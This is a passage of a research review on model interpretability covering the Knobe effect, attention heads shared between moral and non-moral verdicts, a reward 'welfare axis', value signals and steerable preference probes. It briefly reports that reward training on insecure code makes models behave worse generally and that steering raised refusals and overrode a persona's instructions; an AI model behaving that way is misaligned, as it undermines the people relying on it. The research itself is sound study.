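| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.697 | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

Mistral lost almost 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA. Its average score barely changed because it gained about 6 points on MMLU, where finetuning had made it worse, and 3 on a test that asks models to complete everyday descriptions.

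On MMLU, patching moved the scores 80% of the way back to the pretrained model's in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 79% in Gemma. These shifts would be expected if the patch undid much of the finetuning in general and removed the Knobe effect along with it. Llama's TruthfulQA score hardly moved, so the remaining finetuned layers still made some difference. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a patched model can still tell deliberate harm from an accident, which is the ability patching is most likely to impair.

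### Newer models show the effect too

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic experiments with language models as the participants. One was Knobe's, which they ran with both the chairman's case and a second case about a lieutenant and his soldiers. They scored, from 0 to 1, the probability that the models' answers and people's answers support the same conclusion. Models averaged about 0.40 over the 12 experiments, but the four models chosen for a closer check averaged 0.968 on Knobe's.

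These stories are famous, so the models might have remembered the answers. Yet the score was still 0.924 when the researchers paraphrased the stories and 0.916 when they replaced names with general descriptions. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the study in every run and GPT OSS 120b in only 5% of runs, but both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. A model could still have learned the typical answer without being able to name its source.

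This makes it likely that the asymmetry is common in current chat models, not just the older ones Raimondi and colleagues used. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from finetuning or where in the network it arises. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the patching experiment.

### Whether evaluation comes before intention in models

A harmful outcome could raise a model's intention rating in two ways. It could change how the model represents Bill's intention, which would be the reversed order that Knobe proposed for people. Or the model could represent his intention identically in both versions but rate it higher in the harmful one because a low rating would sound like an excuse. Finetuning could well encourage the second. Weeber and colleagues found that finetuned models lean towards socially desirable answers when they judge people described in short vignettes, although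 they studied bias against social groups.

A probe for intention could distinguish between these explanations, which the ratings can't do. If its reading is higher when the gadget kills babies than when it helps them, the outcome has affected the appraisal itself. If the readings are equal and only the ratings differ, the outcome affects the answer at a later stage. Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues' intention probes would need retraining first, because every story in their benchmark ends badly and a probe trained only on such stories may not work on good outcomes.

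Steering could then test the order. Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues strengthened intention and got harsher judgments of blame, which fits the traditional theories, but they didn't strengthen blame and measure intention. Intention and blame could each affect the other in the same model, and the effect that researchers can produce by steering may not be the one that matters when the model reads an ordinary story. Testing the other direction would require a signal for how bad an outcome is that doesn't already include who meant to cause it. Whether models have a general signal of that kind is a separate question.

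## Whether norm violation has its own machinery

Mocking a crying child is wrong, avoiding the host at a party is rude, and forgetting the tent before a camping trip is unwise. A model might have separate internal parts for moral wrongs and for other broken rules, or it might use one general scale from better to worse for all of them. In the second case, a signal that looks like a judgment about norms may only mean that something is bad.

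Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment in people is separate from other kinds of evaluation. Elliot Turiel treats it as a domain of its own, because people see moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of convention and as wrong whatever an authority says. Jonathan Haidt treats moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this question in 14 open models and found that the components that affect a model's moral answers also affect its answers about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The models represent which of these standards applies, but this information has only a small effect on the verdict.

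### Three explanations for one result

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads in total. Suppose we give a model the prompts "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". It favours words such as "good" for the first and "wrong" for the second. We then copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and the model favours words such as "wrong" less strongly for the second prompt.

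The head could be responding to the prompt's moral subject, its call for a judgment of someone's conduct, or the word "morally", so it may not be a specifically moral head. The table shows how large its effect on other prompts should be in each case.

| What the head responds to | Mocking a child, with "morally" | Mocking a child, without "morally" | Avoiding a host, with or without "morally" | A harvest after a drought, with "morally" |
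|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Any judgment of conduct | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| The word "morally" | Large | Small | Large only with the word | Large |

The first column is the same in every row, so adding more moral prompts that end in "is morally" can't distinguish the explanations. Comparing these prompts with neutral ones that end in "is typically" doesn't help much either, because the content and the last word change together.

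### Matched pairs

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example, with the better version first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
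| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

Five annotators, who didn't know what kind each pair was meant to be, reviewed 242 candidate pairs. For each pair, they chose the better version, said whether it involved judging anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each standard. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed with the intended answer and the intended kind of standard. On the moral scale, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

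Each phrase followed two example sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. The prompt then ended in either "is morally" or "is". The score for the model's answer is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones. A model's preference is its score for the better version minus its score for the worse one.

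The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a finetuned version. In every model, the researchers had already picked the ten heads that seemed most specific to morality, using 73 other moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. The new pairs tested whether these heads were in fact specific to morality.

### Dividing the effect among the heads

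In that first search, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls, and the average effect of a head was 2.25 times as large. When the researchers replaced the controls with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. Most of the apparent moral specificity had come from the original controls, which differed from the moral pairs in their ending, answer words and subject.

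The researchers therefore compared how each pair's total effect is divided among the heads:

effect of head h = score of the worse version with h's output copied from the better version − score of the worse version

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

A model could have three heads whose effects are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 on a moral pair and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on an etiquette pair. The first head's effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total effect is one half on both pairs, because the total is also three times as large.

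For each model, the researchers added up the shares of the ten chosen heads, averaged that sum over each kind of pair, and divided the average for moral norms by the average for other norms. If the heads specialise in morality, the ratio should be well above 1.

### The same heads for wrong, rude and unwise

Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers had chosen in advance as showing no meaningful preference for moral content. Without the word, the heads' share was slightly smaller on moral pairs than on the others, whereas heads specialized for moral content would have a larger share on moral pairs.

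The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads. A slight moral preference (1.12) appeared when the researchers kept "morally" and dropped the two example sentences, but most of it remained (1.08) when the last word was "socially".

A share reflects only the size of an effect, not its direction, so a head could in principle help with moral answers and hinder others. To check whether the models need these heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the preference for the better version fell by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without the word, it fell by 18% and 21%. Replacing the outputs of random sets of ten heads reduced the preference by about 1% on average.

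The heads also matter for text other than the matched pairs the researchers wrote. They tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark, half labelled acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. All the scenarios are moral, so this result doesn't show that the heads are general.

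These losses weaken the models' verdicts, but the models still usually score acceptable scenarios above unacceptable ones. When the prompt ends in "morally", the typical model scores a randomly chosen acceptable scenario above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 90% of the time. With the heads removed, it does so 86% of the time.

Since much of the preference survives, the true moral heads might be elsewhere. To look for them, the researchers chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without. Heads chosen the same way on pairs about other norms gave ratios of 1.01 and 1.12 in favour of those norms, so choosing heads on moral pairs didn't find anything special.

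Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, but the heads may only help the model choose between words like "good" and "wrong". To test this, the researchers showed the model both versions of a pair as options A and B and had it complete "I choose Option" with A or B. Removing the ten heads cut the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but the effect was larger than that of all 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models.

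Llama 3.1 8B provides the clearest evidence that the heads play a real role in judgment. Removing them reduced the model's preference on moral pairs by 44%, compared with 15% in a control task that asked which option contained a given word. In several other models, the heads may contribute mainly to wording the verdict.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also examined features from 14 sparse autoencoders trained on seven of the models. In each autoencoder, an earlier search had found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features turned out to detect the prompt's last word.

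These features were active even on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". Their activity on these phrases was 70% to 99% as high as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without "morally", their activity on the moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

The researchers then tried other wordings. The table shows the features' median activity on moral phrases, relative to "is morally", in the ten autoencoders at layer 7 or deeper.

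| Wording | Activity of the "moral" features |
|---|---|
| [phrase] is morally | 100% |
| [phrase] is ethically | 79% |
| [phrase] is socially | 50% |
| [phrase] is logically | 31% |
| Morally speaking, [phrase] is | 18% |
| [phrase] is | 16% |

Moving "morally" to the start of the sentence suppresses the features almost as completely as deleting the word. The features were mistaken for moral features in the earlier search because most of its neutral prompts ended in "is typically". The same mistake is possible in any study of appraisals whose control texts end in a different question from the test texts.

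A fairer search compared moral phrases with phrases about other norms that had the same ending. Any two groups of phrases differ in some way, so the researchers also counted the features that separate two kinds of norm from the other two. Moral pairs stood out more than any such grouping in 12 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't.

The word "morally" may bring out something specifically moral, or it may just suit moral phrases best. The second explanation has some support, because the etiquette pairs stood out in 5 autoencoders with "socially" but in none with "morally", "logically" or no such word.

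These results are weaker evidence than those about heads. The autoencoders reconstruct each hidden state fairly well but miss most of what changes between the two versions of a pair, so the model could have a moral feature that they don't capture.

### Models know which standard applies

The models can still distinguish moral questions from questions of manners. The researchers showed them five example sentences, then had them complete sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Each model gave the highest probability to the standard that annotators had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five standards.

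The models' hidden states carry information about morality even when the prompt asks only for a general evaluation. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used the hidden state at a given layer to estimate which words the model was on course to produce. At the best layer, the estimates for words such as "morality" separated moral pairs from the others almost perfectly.

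The method also yields a direction for those words. Removing this direction, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened the moral verdict by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts on the other pairs weakened less or not at all. The researchers built the direction from the category words, not the test pairs, so they can't have picked it for happening to work on those pairs.

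Moral phrases tend to be about different topics from phrases about prudence, so some of this might reflect topic. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 23 sets of twins that keep the scenario but change who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the original pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so the hidden state represents the standard and not only the topic.

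The results for neurons were different. In each of four Llama models, the researchers found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% and left other verdicts nearly unchanged. But on the twins, removing these neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons probably respond to the kind of harm at stake rather than to its being a moral matter.

A classifier could also identify, with 83% accuracy, which of the five standards was at stake from what the ten general heads write into the hidden state. It did just as well with ten random heads. Probing the general heads alone would have made them appear to distinguish moral from other norms, but they account for the same share of the effect in both cases.

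### Separate directions for moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its first author is Chenxiao Yu, not the Zhaoxin Yu of the study on blame. The paper uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces all of morality to harm.

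The researchers assembled about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and another 200 about breaches of social convention. One care scenario has a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. For each foundation and layer they computed a direction, for example

care direction = average hidden state on care scenarios − average hidden state on social-convention scenarios

They did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only some of which Liga and colleagues also used. To validate the directions, they tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation lay further along that foundation's direction than non-moral posts.

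At the best layer of each pretrained model, authority and loyalty posts tended to score higher than non-moral posts, but not by much. In the median model, an authority post scored higher than a non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post did so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Choosing the best layer for each moral foundation makes the separation look somewhat better than it is.

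Some foundations are more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, while sanctity was distinct from the others in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although Moral Foundations Theory groups it with care. The models thus represent several moral distinctions, but these don't quite match the theory's.

Steering provides the stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues steered each model along the direction for a moral foundation and had it fill in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering.

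The changes were moderate. The reported slope for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 1.42, so a push a fifth as long as the typical hidden state would raise the score by 1.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Pushes of that size lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

But the main results cover only the matching part of the questionnaire. If pushing towards care also raised the scores for fairness and loyalty, the direction might just represent a tendency to agree with moral statements. In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a questionnaire about general values. They predicted that scores for benevolence and similar values would rise, and that scores for tradition and conformity would fall. The scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases, which gives some reassurance because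 a general tendency to agree wouldn't explain it.

They also checked the scenarios for positive and negative words and found that the foundation scenarios were not consistently more negative than the social-convention ones. The five foundation directions are therefore unlikely to all represent the same general sense of "bad", though this check covers only individual words.

### How both results can hold

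The two studies compare different things. As a rough picture, suppose the hidden state after a phrase is

h = q·g + m

where g is a direction shared by all evaluations, q is how good the event is, and m depends on which standard applies. Comforting and mocking a child involve the same standard, so when Liga and colleagues compare them, m cancels:

h(comforting) − h(mocking) = (q₁ − q₂)·g

Yu and colleagues compare care violations with breaches of convention. Both are bad, so their values of q are similar and mostly cancel, leaving the difference in m, which reflects the concern at stake. A single model can contain this distinction as well as the shared sense of better and worse that the other comparison finds.

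Liga and colleagues computed the average hidden-state difference between the better and worse versions of pairs about non-moral norms, then added it to the hidden state. This made all 14 models evaluate both versions of a pair more favorably, whether the pair was moral, about a non-moral norm, or descriptive. Computing the difference from moral pairs alone gave a very similar direction (cosine similarity 0.72 to 0.94).

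They also computed the average difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms, which is close to what Yu and colleagues did. Adding it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it lowered evaluations of every kind, not just moral ones. This may explain why Yu and colleagues could steer the questionnaire, which asks what someone cares about rather than whether a particular act was wrong.

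Geometric evidence supports the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on small open models, one for each of the five moral foundations and one for liberty. The probes' directions were clearly distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

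Suppose each moral direction is made of a shared part u and an independent part eᵢ, all of length 1 and at right angles:

vᵢ = √c·u + √(1 − c)·eᵢ

If the six directions share one component and are otherwise orthogonal, an average cosine of 0.26 means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this common part is moral or a more general emotional salience. The evaluation direction that Liga and colleagues found is an obvious candidate for at least some of it. Adding probes for rudeness and bad luck would help settle this, because a purely moral component shouldn't appear in them.

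A third approach is to look at which neurons are active. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a platform that lists active neurons with AI-written descriptions. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had a description related to ethics.

Many of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one. In these prompts, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third by activity, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Some prominent neurons and neuron groups had descriptions that echoed the story's setting, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

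The 5% figure doesn't measure how large a role ethics plays in the model's answers, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things and its description may mention only one of them. Dasdan and colleagues also didn't change any neuron's activity, so they can't tell whether the neurons that reflect the setting influence the verdict. They say their results are compatible with steerable moral directions.

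All three approaches covered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which makes them easier to compare.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Ten heads' share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on other norms | 0.90 with "morally", 0.86 without |
| Liga and colleagues | Effect of removing neurons that separate moral pairs from other norms, without "morally" | Moral preference falls by 9%, the others barely change |
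| Yu and colleagues | Response to steering along each foundation | All five scores change, care most and authority less than a fifth as much |
| Dasdan and colleagues | Share of listed neurons with ethics-related descriptions | About 5% |

The rows are consistent with each other. The model uses the same heads for moral and non-moral verdicts, but also has weaker signals specific to moral matters.

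The shared direction is a problem for studies that steer on one moral judgment, because steering along it makes anything look better or worse. If the direction for a narrower judgment such as obligation contains some of the shared direction, steering with it could produce harsher blame without changing which duties the model attributes to a person. Researchers could subtract the shared direction first, as they already do with overlapping appraisals.

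The direction could also serve as the badness signal that a test of the Knobe effect needs. Researchers could compute it from phrases about harvests and lost raffles, in which nobody means any harm.

### Bad luck and bad behaviour

The ten heads' share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on the descriptive pairs. But the two sets also differ in subject, since the descriptive pairs are all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, and the others are all about what someone does. The larger share may reflect that difference rather than a response to judgments of conduct.

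Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. For example, someone wins or loses the raffle at the village fair, or gets through the winter with or without a cold.

Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same on these pairs as on pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09) and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things. The extra fifth came from the presence of a person rather than the breaking of a norm. With "morally", the share for norms was 1.11 times the share for luck, so the moral wording brings out some difference. Three language models checked these pairs instead of the annotators and were somewhat more lenient.

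Losing a raffle is unpleasant, but it breaks no rule and nobody is to blame. Attention heads that contribute as much to judging a lost raffle as to judging a rude guest seem to track valence more than norm violation. A model may call mocking a child "wrong" largely through the same mechanism it uses to call a cold "bad".

This resembles Lazarus's appraisal theory, which treats norms as part of goal congruence, more than Scherer's, which gives them a separate check at the end. The layers show no sign of a late norm check either. In moral pairs and pairs about other norms, the difference between the two versions moves on from the edited words after about a quarter of the network's depth. In descriptive pairs about things, it stays on those words until nearly halfway through the network. However, the descriptive phrases have a different grammatical form, so the timing is only weak evidence against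 Scherer's order.

The models also only had to choose between "good" and "bad", which doesn't require representing why something is bad. Choosing between anger and sadness would. A student whose teacher marked her exam unfairly and a student who had a fever both suffer a bad outcome, but only the first can be angry about a broken norm. The information about standards hardly affects a simple verdict, but it might matter much more for an emotion or a judgment of blame. Nobody appears to have tested this by removing that information and then asking a model for an emotion or a judgment of blame.

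Even "valence" may be too specific a name for what the heads respond to. Losing a raffle is unpleasant, but it also means not getting what the person presumably wanted. None of the phrases includes the person's goal, so they can't be used to separate pleasantness from goal congruence. A more revealing test would use someone who donated the raffle prize and hopes not to win it back.

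## Signals of goal success, failure and preference

When a model does a task itself, researchers know the goal because they set it, unlike with the raffle phrases. They can then look for signals that change as the model succeeds or fails. Several experiments from 2026 found such signals about the model's own work rather than about a character in a story.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a website's login page. The result of a login test is relevant to that goal whether the test passes or fails, but only a pass is congruent with it. Preference is what the assistant picks when it has a choice. Given the choice between repairing the page and writing a short story, it might pick the story but still repair the page well if the user insists.

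A congruence signal may reflect a success that has just happened, or it may estimate how likely the work is to succeed in the end. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards and penalties, researchers call this estimate "value".

### A maze with meaningless symbols

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied what reward does inside a model when nothing else about the task is good or bad. Rewarded behavior usually has associations of its own. A model rewarded for writing insecure code may start to behave worse in general, because insecure code is associated with carelessness and malice in its training text. The researchers therefore built a maze out of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. A ruler earned a reward, a card index brought a penalty, and a receipt marked ordinary path.

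Each prompt gave the model's location and the symbols in the four neighbouring squares, rather than a picture of the maze, and asked it to move north, east, south or west (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). The prompt didn't explain which symbol was good, so the model could learn this only through training. *functional-wellbeing*, David Africa's public replication of the work, lists the rewards as +20 for the ruler, −10 for the card index and −0.1 for each step along the path.

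The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters. After training it, Han and colleagues averaged its hidden states at the moment it chose a move, separately for moves onto each kind of square, and computed

reward direction = ruler average − average of the other two

penalty direction = card index average − average of the other two

The two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. This suggests a single axis from failure to success rather than two unrelated signals.

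But the formula itself produces some of that opposition. Suppose the three averages form an equilateral triangle, meaning the model represents the three symbols as merely different from one another. If the formula subtracts the mean of the other two averages from each one, each direction points from the triangle's centre towards a corner. Any two directions are then 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, even if the model has no axis of success.

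Subtracting only the path average from each of the other two averages avoids this problem, because the same triangle then gives an angle of 60 degrees and a cosine of +0.5. In a discussion under his summary of the paper, Han reports that the directions are still opposed when he does this, so the formula can't fully explain the opposition.

Africa found a cosine of −0.54 in Qwen3-4B and −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, averaged over the late layers. Early in Qwen3-14B's training, the cosine was +0.15. In Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't mastered the maze, it ended at +0.09. The opposition therefore seems to appear as a model learns the task, although three models are too few to be sure.

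### What the maze axis does elsewhere

The axis also responds to success on tasks unrelated to mazes. On mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, hidden states lay further towards the reward end when the model's answer was correct than when it was wrong. This difference remained when Han and colleagues compared answers in which the model was about equally confident.

But the model was sometimes told whether it had succeeded. Williams points out that on a set of grade-school maths problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured the axis immediately afterwards. On those problems, the axis may reflect the verdict rather than the quality of the answer.

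Steering gave a consistent set of effects. Pushing towards the penalty end had four:

- The model described itself and its situation more negatively.
- It kept interrupting sound calculations with remarks like "Actually, no — I think I made a typo".
- It gave a lower probability to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.
- It refused more requests.

Pushing towards the reward end had the opposite effect. The refusals don't fit the other results, since a low estimate of its success at arithmetic would not obviously lead a model to refuse a request. The axis may also contain something besides an estimate of success, such as a general tendency to stop.

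Han and colleagues argue that maze training didn't create this axis. When they used the directions from the trained model to steer the model from before maze training, they got the same effects on tone, backtracking, confidence and refusal. They also got these effects in a model that had only been pretrained. The model's hidden states for the ruler and the card index lined up with good and bad emotions only after maze training, so training apparently moved the two symbols onto an axis that the model already had.

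Swapping which emoji earned the reward produced the same effects, so they don't depend on anything special about rulers. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that the effects also largely persisted when the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means copying example answers rather than earning rewards. Reward may therefore matter less than the title suggests. The axis could separate moves that the model has learned to make from moves that it has learned to avoid, however it learned them.

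The researchers call the maze axis a functional welfare axis, meaning that the model behaves as if things were going well or badly for its goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The axis overlaps only slightly with emotional valence. Its cosine with the main direction along which emotion vectors differ, which roughly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, is 0.12. Squaring this gives 0.014, so that direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the axis's squared length. Two random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

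There is also little sign that it measures liking. Han included questions about how the model regarded the emoji and tentatively concluded that it didn't "like" the rewarded one outside the maze, though he says he didn't study this rigorously.

### Being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for the forward-looking kind of congruence in Qwen3-8B, without training it on anything. They used 300 scripted conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant works out the rule. In the next paragraph it writes, the researchers took

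value direction = average hidden state after the rule is satisfied − average before

If the rule is to include a dash, everything after the dash counts as success. In conversations with 25 new rules, a randomly chosen word after the crucial point scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen word before it at least 95% of the time.

The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, including in the new conversations, so the direction might partly measure position. The tests on other tasks are therefore more convincing. On competition mathematics problems, the reading dropped just before the model wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and changed its approach. Steering upwards made these changes rarer, and steering downwards made them more common. Steering upwards also made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less likely when asked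 whether it would be incorrect. A direction that only made the model more agreeable would have made "yes" more likely for both questions.

The code results are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with degraded copies. The value reading was generally higher for the originals, but the gap was larger when they had renamed every variable to a single letter than when they had introduced a logical bug. Renaming makes a program uglier but doesn't change whether it works, so an estimate of success should fall more for the bug. In code, at least, the axis may respond to how tidy or familiar the text looks as much as to whether it will work.

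The same study has evidence that helps distinguish success from preference. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of items. The chosen word had the highest value reading in 21% of trials before training, about chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards. But the reading rose only when the word appeared in the assistant's own answer, not when it appeared among the user's options. Raising the value signal on one of the user's options also didn't make the model pick it more often.

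This result would be expected if the axis reflects how the assistant's work is going. A model trained to say "grapefruit" succeeds when it says the word, but not when it reads the word on a list. The result also suggests that the signal reflects the assistant's own output rather than anything good in the conversation.

The separation isn't complete, because a trained preference can affect the estimate of success. When the researchers told the retrained models to use their favourite word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Using the word apparently made the models more confident in their programs, even though it had nothing to do with the code.

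### What a model chooses

Researchers have to look at choices to find a signal for preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model completed. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests.

They turned these choices into a score for each task, its utility, with a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s. It treats the appeal of a task as varying a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing task A over task B is then

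P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A has an average of 1, B has an average of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics the probe hadn't been trained on, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

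Such a probe could succeed just by recognising the kind of task. If Gemma usually avoids requests for scams, a probe that detects only whether a task involves a scam will predict its choices well, without measuring how the model evaluates scams. The researchers call this the difference between a descriptive and an evaluative signal. For example, coldness is a descriptive property of ice cream, while whether it is good depends on whether someone wants it. To separate the two signals, they kept the task the same and changed the preferences.

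One way was to tell the model to play a persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The researchers gave Gemma 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on matching topics, each followed by a reply that complied, and read the probe at the end of the reply.

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Normal assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
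| Probe on a separate text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers, received the same conversations, including the persona's description, but a probe on it still scored harmful replies lower. The order reversed in Gemma, as it should for an evaluative signal when the preferences reverse.

The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the assistant's reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. Smaller changes to preferences, however, had the expected effect in both models. When the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks on AI painfully dull to finding them fascinating, the matching task showed the largest rise among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

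### Pushing choices around

Gilg and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the model's activations on the words describing one task and subtracted it from those on the words describing the other. In Gemma, the strongest interventions moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The probe's direction also worked when the model played any of six personas, even though they had trained the probe only on the model's normal behaviour.

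When the researchers pushed the harmless task along this direction with the evil persona active, the model chose that task, against its instructions. The effect followed the task they pushed, which is evidence against the explanation that the direction makes the model follow its persona's description more closely.

This is the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found when they raised the value signal on an option and the model's choices stayed the same. The two experiments suggest that "this option is attractive" and "my work is going well" are different signals. But the value experiment used a Qwen model, while the successful preference steering used Gemma, so the comparison isn't clean. Steering along the preference direction also barely changed choices in Qwen-3.5-122B, with a swing of 0.06 against 0.94 in Gemma, although this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. For a clean comparison,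 the same researchers would need to steer along both directions in one model.

The preference probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, so a poor probe doesn't explain why steering was weak in Qwen. One possible reason is that this Qwen model sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken the effect of steering along a single direction.

Even Gemma doesn't depend on this direction to make choices. Removing it left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. Gemma probably has several signals that can produce the same choice, which would explain why amplifying this direction is enough to control a choice even though the direction isn't needed for ordinary ones.

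### Which conversations models say they liked

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measured models' preferences about past events. They put two conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". As in the study of tasks, they fitted an average and a spread to each conversation. Models tended to rank conversations involving creative work or kindness high, and those involving insults or attempts to get around their safety training low.

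For twelve open models, the researchers trained probes to predict the average and spread for each conversation from the hidden state at the last token. The probes' scores predicted 82.9% of the models' choices, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices. The second figure is close to the best possible accuracy when each conversation is summarised with two numbers, so the probes lost little by using hidden states instead.

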